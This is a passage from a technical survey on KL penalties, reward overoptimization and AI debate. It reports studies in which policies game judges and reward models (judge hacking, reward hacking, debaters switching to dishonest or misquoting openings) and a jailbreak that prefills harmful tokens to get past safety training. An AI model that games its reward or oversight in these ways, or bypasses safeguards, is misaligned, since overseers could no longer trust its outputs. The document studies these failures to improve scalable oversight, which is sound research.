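Cohen and colleagues also tested a real language model, Mixtral-8x7B without instruction tuning, which played both teacher and student in a written conversation. A sentiment classifier scored how positive each student reply was, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that score as its reward. Each episode ended after 256 tokens. They used reinforcement learning to train a small network that adjusted Mixtral's token probabilities for the teacher, and they measured the teacher's KL divergence from the original Mixtral.

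They first tried the usual fixed penalty per token but couldn't find a value that worked. Once the agent discovered a strategy with high enough reward, the penalty became too small to matter, and a penalty large enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning anything. They then set a hard limit on the total KL divergence per episode, 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others. At each token, the network chose what fraction of the remaining budget to use.

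With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty student reply counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and short turns fit more replies into 256 tokens. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which fit in still more. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few empty turns. After several of them, Mixtral, the starting model, predicts another, so staying silent adds almost no KL. With a budget of 10 nats, the teacher used nearly all of it moving toward silence but became only partly silent.

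GPT-3.5 compared pairs of transcripts from the three policies:

| Pair compared | First judged better | First judged more complex and unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral against the 20-nat teacher | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| Mixtral against the 10-nat teacher | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| 10-nat teacher against the 20-nat teacher | 82.3% | 85.7% |

If a policy uses all 10 nats of KL divergence on one constant habit, the starting model must have had about a 1 in 22,000 chance of showing that habit. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student who has just written "I didn't want to bother you." They infer that the trained teacher was probably more than 10 nats from the people Mixtral imitates, even though it stayed within 10 nats of Mixtral.

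By their account, the result fits the claim that an imitator gives some probability to simple behaviour that people don't show, and that reinforcement learning finds it. It doesn't confirm that nearly optimal behaviour is simple in general, since silence is simple for reasons unrelated to this reward. The experiment also covers only one task with seven runs, one of which they set aside because it had learned too little. Part of the teacher's gain came from fitting in more replies, and a debater rewarded once at the end of a debate can't gain that way.

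### Total budgets and per-token budgets

Cohen and colleagues then doubled the episode length to 512 tokens and kept the same total KL budgets, which halved the average KL per token. Empty replies were about as frequent as before at 10 nats and more frequent at 20, so a lower KL per token did not mean more normal behavior. A longer conversation has more turns after the switch, and those turns use little of the budget.

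They conclude that developers should count total KL. Small per-token divergences add up over a long debate, and the average can hide a sudden change. A debater that uses 7 nats on its first sentence and then follows the starting model for 2,000 tokens has an average of about 0.0035 nats per token, which looks negligible on a training dashboard.

A cap on the KL at every token, rather than on the average, would prevent that single jump, but the debater could still switch. Suppose it can switch to a dishonest manner at the start of each speech, and the starting model does this 1 time in 1,000. A cap of 0.11 nats at that point lets the debater raise the probability to 4%. In a debate with 20 speeches, it would then switch at some point 56% of the time. If the starting model tends to stay in a manner once it has begun, a cap on every token delays the switch, but only a limit on the total KL also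 restricts how often it happens.

### An imitator that asks for help

To fix this, Cohen and colleagues propose changing the starting model. A Bayesian imitator averages over the predictors that fit its data, so a behaviour keeps some probability if any of them gives it some. Their *pessimistic* imitator instead gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible predictor gives it.

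Suppose three plausible predictors disagree about how a trusted debater would respond to a hard question:

| Response | Predictor A | Predictor B | Predictor C | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer it directly | 90% | 92% | 85% | 89% | 85% |
| Change the subject | 8% | 7% | 15% | 10% | 7% |
| Invent a quotation | 2% | 1% | 0% | 1% | 0% |

The lowest probabilities add up to only 92%. In the other 8% of cases, the imitator takes no action and asks a person for help.

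If the true demonstrator is among the plausible predictors, the pessimistic imitator never gives any action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. A policy's KL divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the demonstrator, so any upper limit on the first also applies to the second. By keeping more predictors in the plausible set, Cohen and colleagues can make the chance that the demonstrator ever drops out as small as they like. Requests for help also become rarer over time, because the sum of the cubes of the help probabilities over all future steps is finite.

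Nobody knows how to build this imitator at a practical scale. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might be a step toward it, but they wouldn't rely on one where mistakes could be catastrophic. They also acknowledge that staying close to human behaviour could prevent superhuman performance. Debate would reach that limit early, because a single predictor can rule out an original proof by giving it zero probability, just as it can rule out the invented quotation.

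### Unbounded and bounded judges

A small KL divergence can accompany a badly misdirected reward, even if the starting model is exactly the policy a developer trusts. Kwa and colleagues write the reward as an output's true value plus an error, and study the case where the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential in t.

For example, suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³. A policy could copy the starting model except that, 1 time in 100, it produces an output whose error is above 1,000. This raises its average reward by about 15, with a KL of 0.15 nats. If it instead produces errors above a million, 1 time in 100,000, the average reward again rises by about 15, but the KL is only 0.0003 nats. As the threshold rises and these outputs become proportionally rarer, the KL goes to zero, and so does the change in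 true value, because almost every output still comes from the starting model. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If the error were normally distributed with standard deviation 1, a KL of 0.0003 nats could raise the average error by at most 0.024.

If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty makes the average true value grow without limit. This can fail without independence. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true value, but occurs only in outputs of middling value. Selecting for very high reward then picks middling outputs with large positive errors, and the expected true value falls back to that of the starting model.

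Kwa and colleagues measured the scores of two open reward models and found them roughly normal in most tests, which suggests light tails. Overoptimization of reward models still occurs in practice, and they think this is probably because errors and true value are not independent.

A debate judge whose score lies between 0 and 1 cannot have a heavy-tailed error, so catastrophic Goodhart in this sense cannot happen. Kwa and colleagues also say that a bounded reward prevents it. *Pinsker's inequality* limits the change in the average of any quantity between 0 and 1 to √(KL/2). At 0.02 nats, the judge's average verdict and the arguments' true average quality, measured on the same scale, can each change by at most 0.1. At 2 nats the limit is 1, the full range of the scale, so there is no guarantee. The KL budgets in the Mixtral experiment were far above 2 nats.

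Bounding the judge's score leaves two problems. First, the harm from an action may be unbounded even if its score is not. Raising the frequency of a disastrous action from one in a million to one in a thousand requires a KL divergence of only 0.006 nats, and at β = 0.01 training would favour this if the action won 7 percentage points more often. Second, ordinary judge errors can lead to bad strategies without heavy-tailed rewards. The debater that earned 0.1 more for misleading arguments became almost entirely dishonest at 4.6 nats, although its reward always stayed between 0 and 1.

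The protection also depends on which score the developer uses as the reward. Judges often compute a raw score, such as log-odds, and then convert it to a probability. The raw score has no upper limit, so training on it makes extreme errors possible again. However, Kwa and colleagues warn that squeezing a reward into a fixed range can discard real information. For example, a trading agent with capped rewards has no reason to avoid enormous losses. Capping the reward discards less information when a debate is about a yes-or-no question.

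With a pass/fail verifier, if one in ten of the starting model's accepted solutions is wrong, then one in ten of the accepted solutions in the target distribution is wrong too, at any β. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) makes the more general point that a KL penalty holding a model to the starting model's mix of accepted outputs helps only if that mix is better than the one training would reach without the penalty. In one of its experiments, training without a strong penalty reduced reward hacking. Raising β to 0.3 removed that benefit and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

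### Penalizing the situations a policy reaches

A policy can also go wrong through many small changes. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, describe a simulated insulin controller whose reward counts the price of insulin but not the patient's health. The trained controller gives only slightly less insulin than the original at each step, but over time the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. They propose penalizing divergence in the *occupancy measure*, which is how often the policy reaches each situation and takes each action there, instead of divergence in its choices at each step.

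They also replace KL with the *chi-squared divergence* (χ²), which averages the ratio of the two probabilities itself, minus 1, where KL averages its logarithm. For two-option changes the difference is large:

| Change in how often a policy does something | KL (nats) | χ² |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 90% | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| 0.1% to 5% | 0.15 | 2.4 |
| 1 in a million to 10% | 1.06 | 10,000 |

With χ² they can prove a lower limit on the change in true reward. Let r be the correlation between the judge's reward and the true reward over what the starting model does, and measure both rewards in standard deviations. Then

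$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{measured gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

If r is 0.8 and the measured gain is 1, a χ² of 2 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.19. A χ² of 4 guarantees only that the true reward falls by no more than 0.25. A debate developer could estimate r before training by having people check the judge's verdicts on a sample of the starting model's debates.

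Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in simulated traffic, pandemic and insulin tasks, a small grid world, and RLHF. In the insulin task, where higher scores are better, the original policy scored −72.6. Training with no penalty lowered the score to −599, while a KL penalty on actions kept it near the original, at −73.4. A χ² penalty on situations and actions raised it to −47.6, close to the −43.4 from training on the true reward. In RLHF, where the penalties differ only in the choice of divergence, χ² scored slightly higher than KL (16.94 against 16.81), and the original policy scored 16.37.

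*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested penalties on the situations a policy visits, in tasks where the best policy is far from the starting one. Often no penalty strength stopped the reward hacking without also blocking the real improvement.

For a model that writes a single text, the two penalties are equal when both use KL divergence. Laidlaw and colleagues prove this equality for deterministic environments where each state can arise from only one sequence of actions. Both conditions hold here because the state is the text so far. An opponent makes a debate random, but the opponent's replies add nothing to the KL divergence, so the penalties are still equal if the state is the full transcript.

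The insulin failure is therefore closely related to the per-token problem. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that a penalty on action probabilities cannot guarantee an improvement in general, but their proof averages the penalty over steps and uses an environment that runs long enough for a tiny average change to add up. A debater can't drift that far without exceeding a limit on total KL over the transcript.

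Occupancy could still be useful if the developer describes the situation more coarsely, such as by which claims the judge currently believes. The KL divergence between two policies' summaries is never larger than the divergence between their full transcripts. Penalizing only the summary divergence would let a debater change its wording freely but still penalize it for leaving the judge with unusual beliefs. It is hard to write a summary that includes the beliefs that matter. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate such divergences by training a second network to tell the two policies' situations apart, which adds another model that could be wrong.

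### Switching manner in the opening words

Safety training also changes a model's predictions most at the start of a response. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared how safety-tuned models and their pretrained versions predict each token of harmful answers to harmful requests. The KL divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests, and much of its safety depended on that opening.

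When Qi and colleagues made the pretrained Llama model begin its responses with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful responses fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. When they started the safety-tuned model's response with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it produced harmful content 42.1% of the time, and with 40 tokens, 57.0%. Their explanation is that a model that always refuses immediately never generates the middle of a harmful answer during training, so training never teaches it what to do there.

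A debater could have the same weakness. Suppose its starting model was tuned to be fair but opens one speech in 1,000 by misquoting its opponent. If the model's fairness depends mostly on how a speech begins, it will continue unfairly after the misquotation. A fine-tuned debater that always opens this way adds 6.9 nats of KL divergence for the opening and almost none for the rest of the speech. Measuring the fairness of the starting model's ordinary speeches would not reveal this, but writing the misquotation into the transcript and letting the model continue would.

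Qi and colleagues' remedy is to train on examples that begin with a harmful answer and then turn into a refusal. They fine-tuned the safety-tuned Llama model on 256 of these, together with ordinary instructions to preserve its other abilities. This cut the rate of harmful answers after 40 prewritten harmful tokens from 57.0% to 4.5%, while the model's win rate on a general test of helpfulness fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages also extends the effect of safety training to later tokens. At tokens 20 to 100, staged training suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training did.

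For a debater, the equivalent would be speeches that begin with a misquotation and then correct it. Training on them would raise the KL of staying dishonest at every turn. If, for illustration, the two rates above were a starting debater's chances of continuing a deception at each turn, continuing it for five turns would require a KL of 2.8 nats before the extra training and 15.5 nats after it.

Qi and colleagues also limited how far fine-tuning could shift the model's predictions for the first five tokens of an answer, with a much looser limit on later tokens. Standard fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised the chat model's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 88.9%. With the limits, the rate was 4.6%, and the model learned harmless tasks almost as well as with standard fine-tuning.

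In debate, the same idea would mean a higher β on the opening words of each speech and of any hidden reasoning, where the judge couldn't see a switch. This would suit a debater whose starting model opens honestly, but not a critic that nearly always begins by agreeing, because training needs to change that opening. A developer would do better to change the critic's opening through its prompt first, then apply the higher β.

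## What have debate experiments with bounded optimization shown?

Researchers can test how a judge copes with small departures from the starting model without training anything. They select speeches with best-of-n or a quantilizer and check whether the selected answers are right. Both methods cap the KL divergence from the starting model in advance, however badly the judge errs. The cap is 1.4 nats for best-of-10 and 2.0 for best-of-20. Researchers can increase n and note where accuracy starts to fall.

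Earlier work on reward models found that reinforcement learning uses more KL than best-of-n to reach the same score, so an effect that appears at 1.4 nats of best-of-n selection might appear only at a higher KL in reinforcement learning.

### A tree of solutions, critiques and rebuttals

In 2026 Arcadia Alignment, a research group, used this dial on both sides of a debate. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. That is about 52,500 texts and costs about $500. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, then judged whether the solution was correct by answering "yes" or "no", and its probability of "yes" was the proposer's score.

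The researchers worked through the resulting tree from the inside out:

1. For each critique, they favoured the rebuttals that raised the score most, as a best-of-r proposer would.
2. For each solution, they favoured the critiques that lowered the score most, as a best-of-m critic would, and took the average score that resulted.
3. They ranked the solutions by those averages and favoured the top ones, as a best-of-n proposer would.
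4. They added up the probability that had landed on solutions that were actually correct.

The last number, the proposer's accuracy, matters more here than the judge's accuracy because debate training is supposed to produce a model that gives right answers. Since all the texts already existed, the researchers could change n, m and r without generating new ones.

The researchers used 28 questions from three sources: LiveCodeBench (competitive programming), miniF2F-LEAN (theorems to prove in the formal language Lean) and ARC-AGI-1 (puzzles about patterns in grids). A computer can check all the answers. The researchers kept only questions that Sonnet solved in more than 5% and at most 60% of eight attempts, so that there was room to improve.

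### Winning more and being right less

On the ten LiveCodeBench questions, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised the proposer's win rate and lowered its accuracy. This is *judge hacking*, winning the judge's approval by exploiting its errors. It already appeared at best-of-10, where the KL divergence is at most 1.4 nats per answer.

This budget is so small that a trick Sonnet used in one solution in 1,000 could make up at most 1% of the solutions selected at best-of-10. Most of the lost accuracy must have come from ordinary wrong solutions that the judge happened to rate highly. Keeping a debater within 1.4 nats of its starting model would not have prevented that loss.

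The same pressure raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points on the ARC puzzles, so selection doesn't become harmful at a fixed number of nats. Its effect depends on whether the solutions the judge prefers are more likely to be right than a random one.

Adding a critic lowered the win rate and raised accuracy on both LiveCodeBench and the Lean proofs. A rebuttal round raised accuracy further on LiveCodeBench and ARC, but on the Lean proofs it lowered accuracy and raised the proposer's win rate.

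More rounds also mean more text, so the researchers gave the proposer extra thinking tokens to match the longest debates. Debate still did better on LiveCodeBench and ARC, but on the Lean proofs extra thinking helped more than debate. The main pattern held with other debaters and judges, and on 30 randomly chosen questions that Sonnet solved only some of the time. Letting the judge reason before its verdict mainly helped the proposer that faced no critic.

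Studies disagree about whether rebuttals help. Elasky and colleagues removed them from debates between untrained models and saw no measurable change, because a single critique already gave most of the benefit. In the 2026 training runs by Kenton and colleagues, adding a rebuttal made a deliberately weakened judge nearly as accurate as the standard judge without one. Rebuttals may be most useful when the judge is weak and the debaters are strongly optimized against it, but nobody has tested this directly.

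### Why a stronger critic added so little

Selecting the critic's best attacks made no measurable difference to accuracy compared with using an unoptimized critic prompted to find flaws. If this result holds up, it removes one of the main reasons for training both sides of a debate.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a judge scores a wrong solution 0.9, or 0.2 if a critique exposes the flaw, and scores a correct solution 0.7 whatever the critic writes. The proposer picks whichever solution scores higher after criticism.

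| Critiques that find the flaw | Wrong solution's score against an ordinary critic | Wrong solution's score against a best-of-10 critic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

Optimizing the critic changes the outcome only in the middle row, where the starting model finds the flaw only occasionally. With either critic, the right solution wins in the top row and loses to the wrong one in the bottom row.

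Results on individual LiveCodeBench questions are consistent with this. Critic optimization helped on five of the ten questions, where the critic could sometimes compute an input that made the program fail. It hurt on one where even the best-of-10 critic never found a failing input and could only list suspicions.

In one of the successes, the judge reached the right verdict but accepted a miscalculated counterexample. The problem is to find how many random moves a piece needs, on average, to visit every point on a branching path, and the program used a wrong formula. A weak critique contained no counterexample and left the score at 0.59. A strong critique used a path of three points with the piece starting in the middle. It gave the true answer as 4 and the formula's answer as 6, which lowered the score to 0. The true answer is 5, because the piece takes one move to reach an end and then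 four on average to reach the other. A critic trained against this judge could learn that a confidently stated number is enough to persuade it, even if the number is wrong.

In a follow-up, the researchers separated two things that extra critiques do. Averaging the judge's score over many ordinary critiques, which gives a steadier estimate of a solution's quality, had a large effect. Selecting the harshest critique had almost no effect, except on LiveCodeBench with rebuttals.

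The test could also have missed a benefit. Best-of-20 over a pool of 50 solutions puts a third of its probability on the top one, so the estimates get noisier at the point where the critic has more to do. The researchers describe the question as open and suggest that critic optimization may start to matter on harder questions, or once the proposer is optimized enough to exploit the ordinary critic.

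### Four cells of an image

A second experiment, from August 2026, used images instead of language so that the players could play perfectly. It recreated a game from Irving and colleagues' 2018 debate paper, in which a weak judge must classify an image after seeing only a small part of it. Each image has 36 cells, and the judge sees four.

In *consultancy*, a single player with no opponent names a class and picks all four cells to support it. In debate, a critic picks two of the four cells and tries to lower the judge's score for the named class. Against a fixed judge, the players use exact minimax play, which means they search every possible sequence of moves and choose the best one.

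The experimenters varied the optimization pressure by turning the players into quantilizers, with a uniformly random choice of cells as the starting distribution. There are 58,905 ways to choose four cells, so a consultant that always shows the best four is 11 nats from random. In a four-turn debate, the proposer's two perfect choices come to 7.1 nats. These figures cover only the choice of cells, since the player always names the class it expects to score best.

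The judge was a small image classifier, trained on randomly chosen cells and then frozen. The table shows how often the named class was correct, and its final column gives the accuracy of a classifier that sees the whole image. The "whitened" versions remove simple statistical differences between classes, which makes the images harder to classify from crude features.

| Images | Random cells | Consultancy, best cells | Four-turn debate, best cells | Whole image |
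|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% | 99.2% |
| Digits, whitened | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.3% | 99.7% |
| Clothing | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.6% | 90.5% |
| Clothing, whitened | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.6% | 97.0% |
| Photographs | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% | 70.9% |
| Photographs, whitened | 44.4% | 31.5% | 40.3% | 69.6% |

Consultancy lost between 3.1 and 22.8 percentage points as optimization pressure rose from none to the maximum, because a perfect consultant finds the rare sets of cells that make the judge confidently wrong. Debate stayed roughly flat, changing by between −4.0 and +1.8 points, because the critic's cells usually prevent such a set from misleading the judge.

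Debate protected the judge from exploitation but gave it little new information. The first column shows the baseline with random cells, where the player names the class that the judge scores highest on average over every possible view, so nobody selects evidence. Even at its best setting, debate between equally strong players beat this baseline by at most 2.9 points, and by less than one point on four of the six image sets. Much more improvement was possible, since an oracle that picked the four most helpful cells for each image brought the judge within about 2 points of the whole-image classifier.

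This baseline is probably stronger here than it would be on other tasks. Random cells of a photograph of a shoe still mostly look like a shoe, whereas random lines from a book rarely answer a particular question about the book.

The experimenters also varied each player's strength separately. A stronger critic made the proposer's named class slightly more accurate on nearly every image set, but it lowered the judge's accuracy because the critic chooses cells to mislead the judge. Measuring only the judge's accuracy would therefore have made the stronger critic look harmful.

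### Training the judge

Debate lost its advantage over consultancy once the judge trained on the evidence the players showed it, with the true class as its target. These runs sampled 1,296 possible plays per image instead of searching all of them, so the consultant's choice of cells diverged from random by about 6 nats.

When the judge could see which class the proposer had named, consultancy reached 94.4% on digits and the best debate reached 94.1%. On whitened clothing images, the best debate did 0.8 points better than consultancy, and four-turn debates did about 8 to 10 points worse. The judge had mostly learned to accept the proposer's claim but score it lower when the cells indicated it was false, which was enough to keep the proposer honest.

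Debate theory assumes that the judge is limited only by computing power. A frozen judge with exploitable habits violates that assumption, and the experimenters suspect that debate helped such a judge by blocking exploits rather than by letting it settle harder questions. But a frozen judge may be the more realistic case for oversight, because the trained judges were trained with the true label for every image, and debate is meant for questions where nobody has one.

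The scoring rule also made a large difference. In one version the critic also had to name a class, and the score was the gap between the two named classes. Both players often named the same class, so the gap was zero and neither had any reason to show useful cells. For judges that couldn't see the named classes, accuracy on digits fell to about 58%, close to what a judge gets from one random view. Making the critic name its class only after all the cells were visible fixed the problem.

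### The best-of-n debates of 2024

Earlier debate research used best-of-n mostly to measure the judge's accuracy. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave debaters a story that the judge couldn't read and assigned each one an answer. The judge became more accurate as best-of-n made debaters more persuasive, but less accurate as it made consultants more persuasive. With best-of-16 in each of three rounds, or at most 5.5 nats per debater, human judges reached 88% accuracy with debate and 78% with consultancy. Persuasiveness gains levelled off beyond best-of-16. A later talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, pointed out that the AI judge had believed the consultant about 90% of the time, which exaggerates the contrast between debate and consultancy. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel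 and colleagues (2024) ran debates on nine tasks and found that best-of-n had little effect on the judge's accuracy.

### Selection as a stand-in for training

None of these experiments changed a language model's weights. Arcadia Alignment's researchers give arguments on both sides of whether they predict what training would do.

One objection is that best-of-10 resembles a single step of training, whereas real training takes many steps. They answer that best-of-10 selects outputs directly, while a training step changes them only through a small update to the weights. In their trees the proposer's win rate moved by more than 20 percentage points, far more than one step of reinforcement learning would achieve, and in some settings judge hacking had already begun. They also cite earlier research on reward models, in which accuracy plotted against win rate followed a similar curve for best-of-n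 and reinforcement learning, with reinforcement learning going further along it. If so, the slope of the curve should carry over to training even if the final accuracy doesn't. They add that the correspondence is less clear with two players.

The experiments differ from a real run in ways that weaken the comparison. The judge in the main experiments answered in one token, whereas a judge in a real run would probably reason first. Sonnet ran without hidden reasoning to save money, so the critic often announced several flaws and withdrew them before finding a real one. By then, the judge had reason to distrust it. A trained critic with private reasoning could leave out the false starts.

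The researchers call success under selection a necessary but not sufficient condition for success in training. They are clearly right that it isn't sufficient, since a protocol that works at 2 nats of optimization might fail at 10. But "necessary" seems too strong. A critic that never finds the failing input on a hard program could learn to search for one by practising on simpler programs during training, so a protocol that looked useless under best-of-10 might then work.

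Selection can also make a player stronger on a single question than training could make any network of the same size. Best-of-10 selection uses the judge's scores to choose among ten of the critic's attacks on a particular solution, whereas a trained critic has to write its attack without those scores.

### Habits that carry over between questions

A best-of-n tree compares solutions only with other solutions to the same question, and the selection on one question doesn't affect the next. Training updates one set of weights on thousands of questions, so it favours whatever raises the score across all of them.

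Suppose 1% of a model's solutions include the sentence "I have checked every edge case", which raises the judge's score by 0.05 on any question, and that scores otherwise vary with a standard deviation of 0.2. With best-of-10, only about 1.4% of the selected solutions include the sentence, because the bonus is small compared with the other differences between solutions. A policy in training has to answer before the judge scores it, so it has trouble learning which of its solutions to a new question the judge will like, but it can easily learn to include the sentence. If training put the same KL divergence as best-of-10, about 1.4 nats, into that habit alone, about 45% of solutions would include it.

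Arcadia Alignment's researchers call this a main gap in their method and plan to compare the method with full training runs. Because of the gap, they could miss good habits, such as a critic learning to test small inputs before writing anything, as well as bad ones. Selection also doesn't train the opponent. Every critique in the tree responds to a solution written by the starting model, and a proposer trained for weeks might write solutions that those critics never had to attack.

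## What happens when optimization moves far from the starting model?

Best-of-n can't move a policy very far from the starting model, because the KL divergence between them grows only with the logarithm of n. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, and a run without a KL penalty can end more than a hundred nats from the starting model. The best-known measurements of how quality changes with KL divergence date from 2022 and used models that are now several generations old. Later work mostly extends those measurements or tries to avoid the loss of quality at high KL divergence.

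### Reward and the square root of KL

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained assistants with 13 million to 52 billion parameters, using rewards from a *preference model*, a network that predicts which of two responses people would prefer. When they plotted reward against the square root of the KL divergence, each run followed a roughly straight line, and the lines for different model sizes were roughly parallel.

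Nobody had optimized the starting model for this reward, so a small change to it can raise the reward in proportion to the size of the change. The KL divergence is zero at the starting model and can't be negative, so for small changes it grows with the square of the change. For example, raising a critic's attack rate from 10% to 12% gives a KL divergence of 0.0021 nats, and raising it from 10% to 14% gives 0.0080. The second change raises the reward twice as much for nearly four times the divergence.

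Bai and colleagues conjectured that while the line stays straight, training may only be making some existing behaviours more common, and that a bend might mark a new skill. They admitted that this distinction was subtle and perhaps ill-defined. They also guessed that the line might be an upper limit on the reward available at a given KL divergence.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved a version of that guess for rewards that follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy whose KL divergence from the starting model is K nats can raise the average reward by at most σ√(2K). The target distributions for different values of β follow this same curve.

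However, the reward in these results is the score that training optimizes, which may differ from what people want. Bai and colleagues checked this by splitting their preference data in half and training a preference model on each half. They trained policies against one model and scored them with the other. The two models' scores agreed early in training, but later the second model's scores fell behind, which suggests that the policies were exploiting errors in the first model. Larger preference models were more robust. Earlier in the project, some policies learned to recommend therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure, because such replies scored well on harmlessness.

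### Where true reward turns down

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the gap directly. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller *proxy* reward models on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model, then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked the language model's gold score.

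With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these two formulas fitted the change in gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\ln d).$$

The constants a and b (α and β in the original) are fitted separately for each method and depend on the proxy's size and training data. In both formulas, the first term is the square-root law and the second is the loss from exploiting the proxy's errors. This loss grows as d² under best-of-n and more slowly, as d ln d, under reinforcement learning.

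The table uses invented constants (a = 1 and b = 0.2 for best-of-n, a = 0.6 and b = 0.2 for reinforcement learning) to show the two shapes.

| KL divergence (nats) | n needed for best-of-n | Gold gain, best-of-n | Gold gain, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 150 | 1.20 | 0.92 |
| 9 | 22,000 | 1.20 | 1.14 |
| 25 | 200 billion | 0 | 1.39 |
| 55 | out of reach | – | 1.48 |
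| 400 | out of reach | – | 0.02 |

Under the best-of-n formula, the gain falls back to zero at four times the KL divergence where it peaks. Under the reinforcement learning formula, it does so at about 7.4 times. Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the starting model, where its slope is infinite.

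The proxy score kept rising while the gold score fell, and it eventually grew roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence. A developer therefore can't use Bai and colleagues' straight line to detect when true quality has started to fall.

Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall in true reward. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions with equal variance, true reward would rise half as much as the proxy score and never decline. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better, which was true in that data, and keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

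They didn't expect their policies to be able to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and they warn that the curves may break down for models that can. Debate trains models to persuade a judge, so strong debaters are a likely place for the curves to break down.

### The KL penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, then repeated it with penalties of several strengths. The gold score depended only on the policy's KL divergence from the starting model, not on the penalty. A penalty made the run settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping it early would have done. It also raised the proxy score at a given divergence, but not the gold score. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be very sensitive to training settings.

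The KL penalty still determines when the policy stops moving away from the starting model. Without it, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so a run at 5 nats after 1,000 steps would reach about 80 nats after 4,000. A developer who relies on early stopping has to choose the stopping point carefully, and can't use the proxy score to find it because the score is still rising.

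Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold score at almost the same KL divergence, so the larger model didn't overoptimize sooner. Gao and colleagues suggest that the Bayesian reading might explain this. If training only reweights a prior, a larger model may be a better prior without being a stronger optimizer.

Refreshing the reward model can delay the peak. If its errors are corrected in k equal stages and distance adds up across stages, the formula predicts an extra gain of b·d·ln k. Bai and colleagues tested this idea by collecting new comparisons on outputs from their latest policies and retraining the preference model. In a controlled comparison with datasets of equal size, crowdworkers preferred the model trained with the refreshed data.

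### Later tests of the curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tests for the same pattern in methods that train a model directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model. It uses GPT-4's preferences as the measure of true quality. The reinforcement learning formula fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d, which has the same shape as the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well, so the results confirm that quality rises and then falls but don't determine the exact curve. Smaller models and models with tighter KL budgets relied more on simple features such as length.

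Aouad and colleagues asked how far a policy should move given the amount of data behind its reward model. In their theory, M comparisons support a gain of at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

where p is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, extra KL divergence can't add true reward. Even with p = 1, 1,000 comparisons support at most 7.6 nats of useful movement, and 100,000 support 12.2. Ten times as much data adds at most 2.3 nats.

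A test of the prediction used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score reached by each proxy grew roughly with the square root of ln M. For the smallest proxy, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for growth in proportion to ln M and 57% for growth in proportion to M. With noisy labels, the ln M curve fitted the smallest proxy slightly better than the square-root curve. The evidence for slow growth is therefore strong, but the evidence for the exact square root is weaker.

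These tests used best-of-n and a reweighted pool of samples that approximates the target distribution, without training a policy. The theory also assumes that the proxy scores any response that was never compared as average, whereas a debate judge brings knowledge from its pretraining. The numbers are a reason to distrust a judge calibrated on a few hundred labelled debates when the debater is 20 nats from the starting model, but they are not exact limits.

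### Training without the penalty

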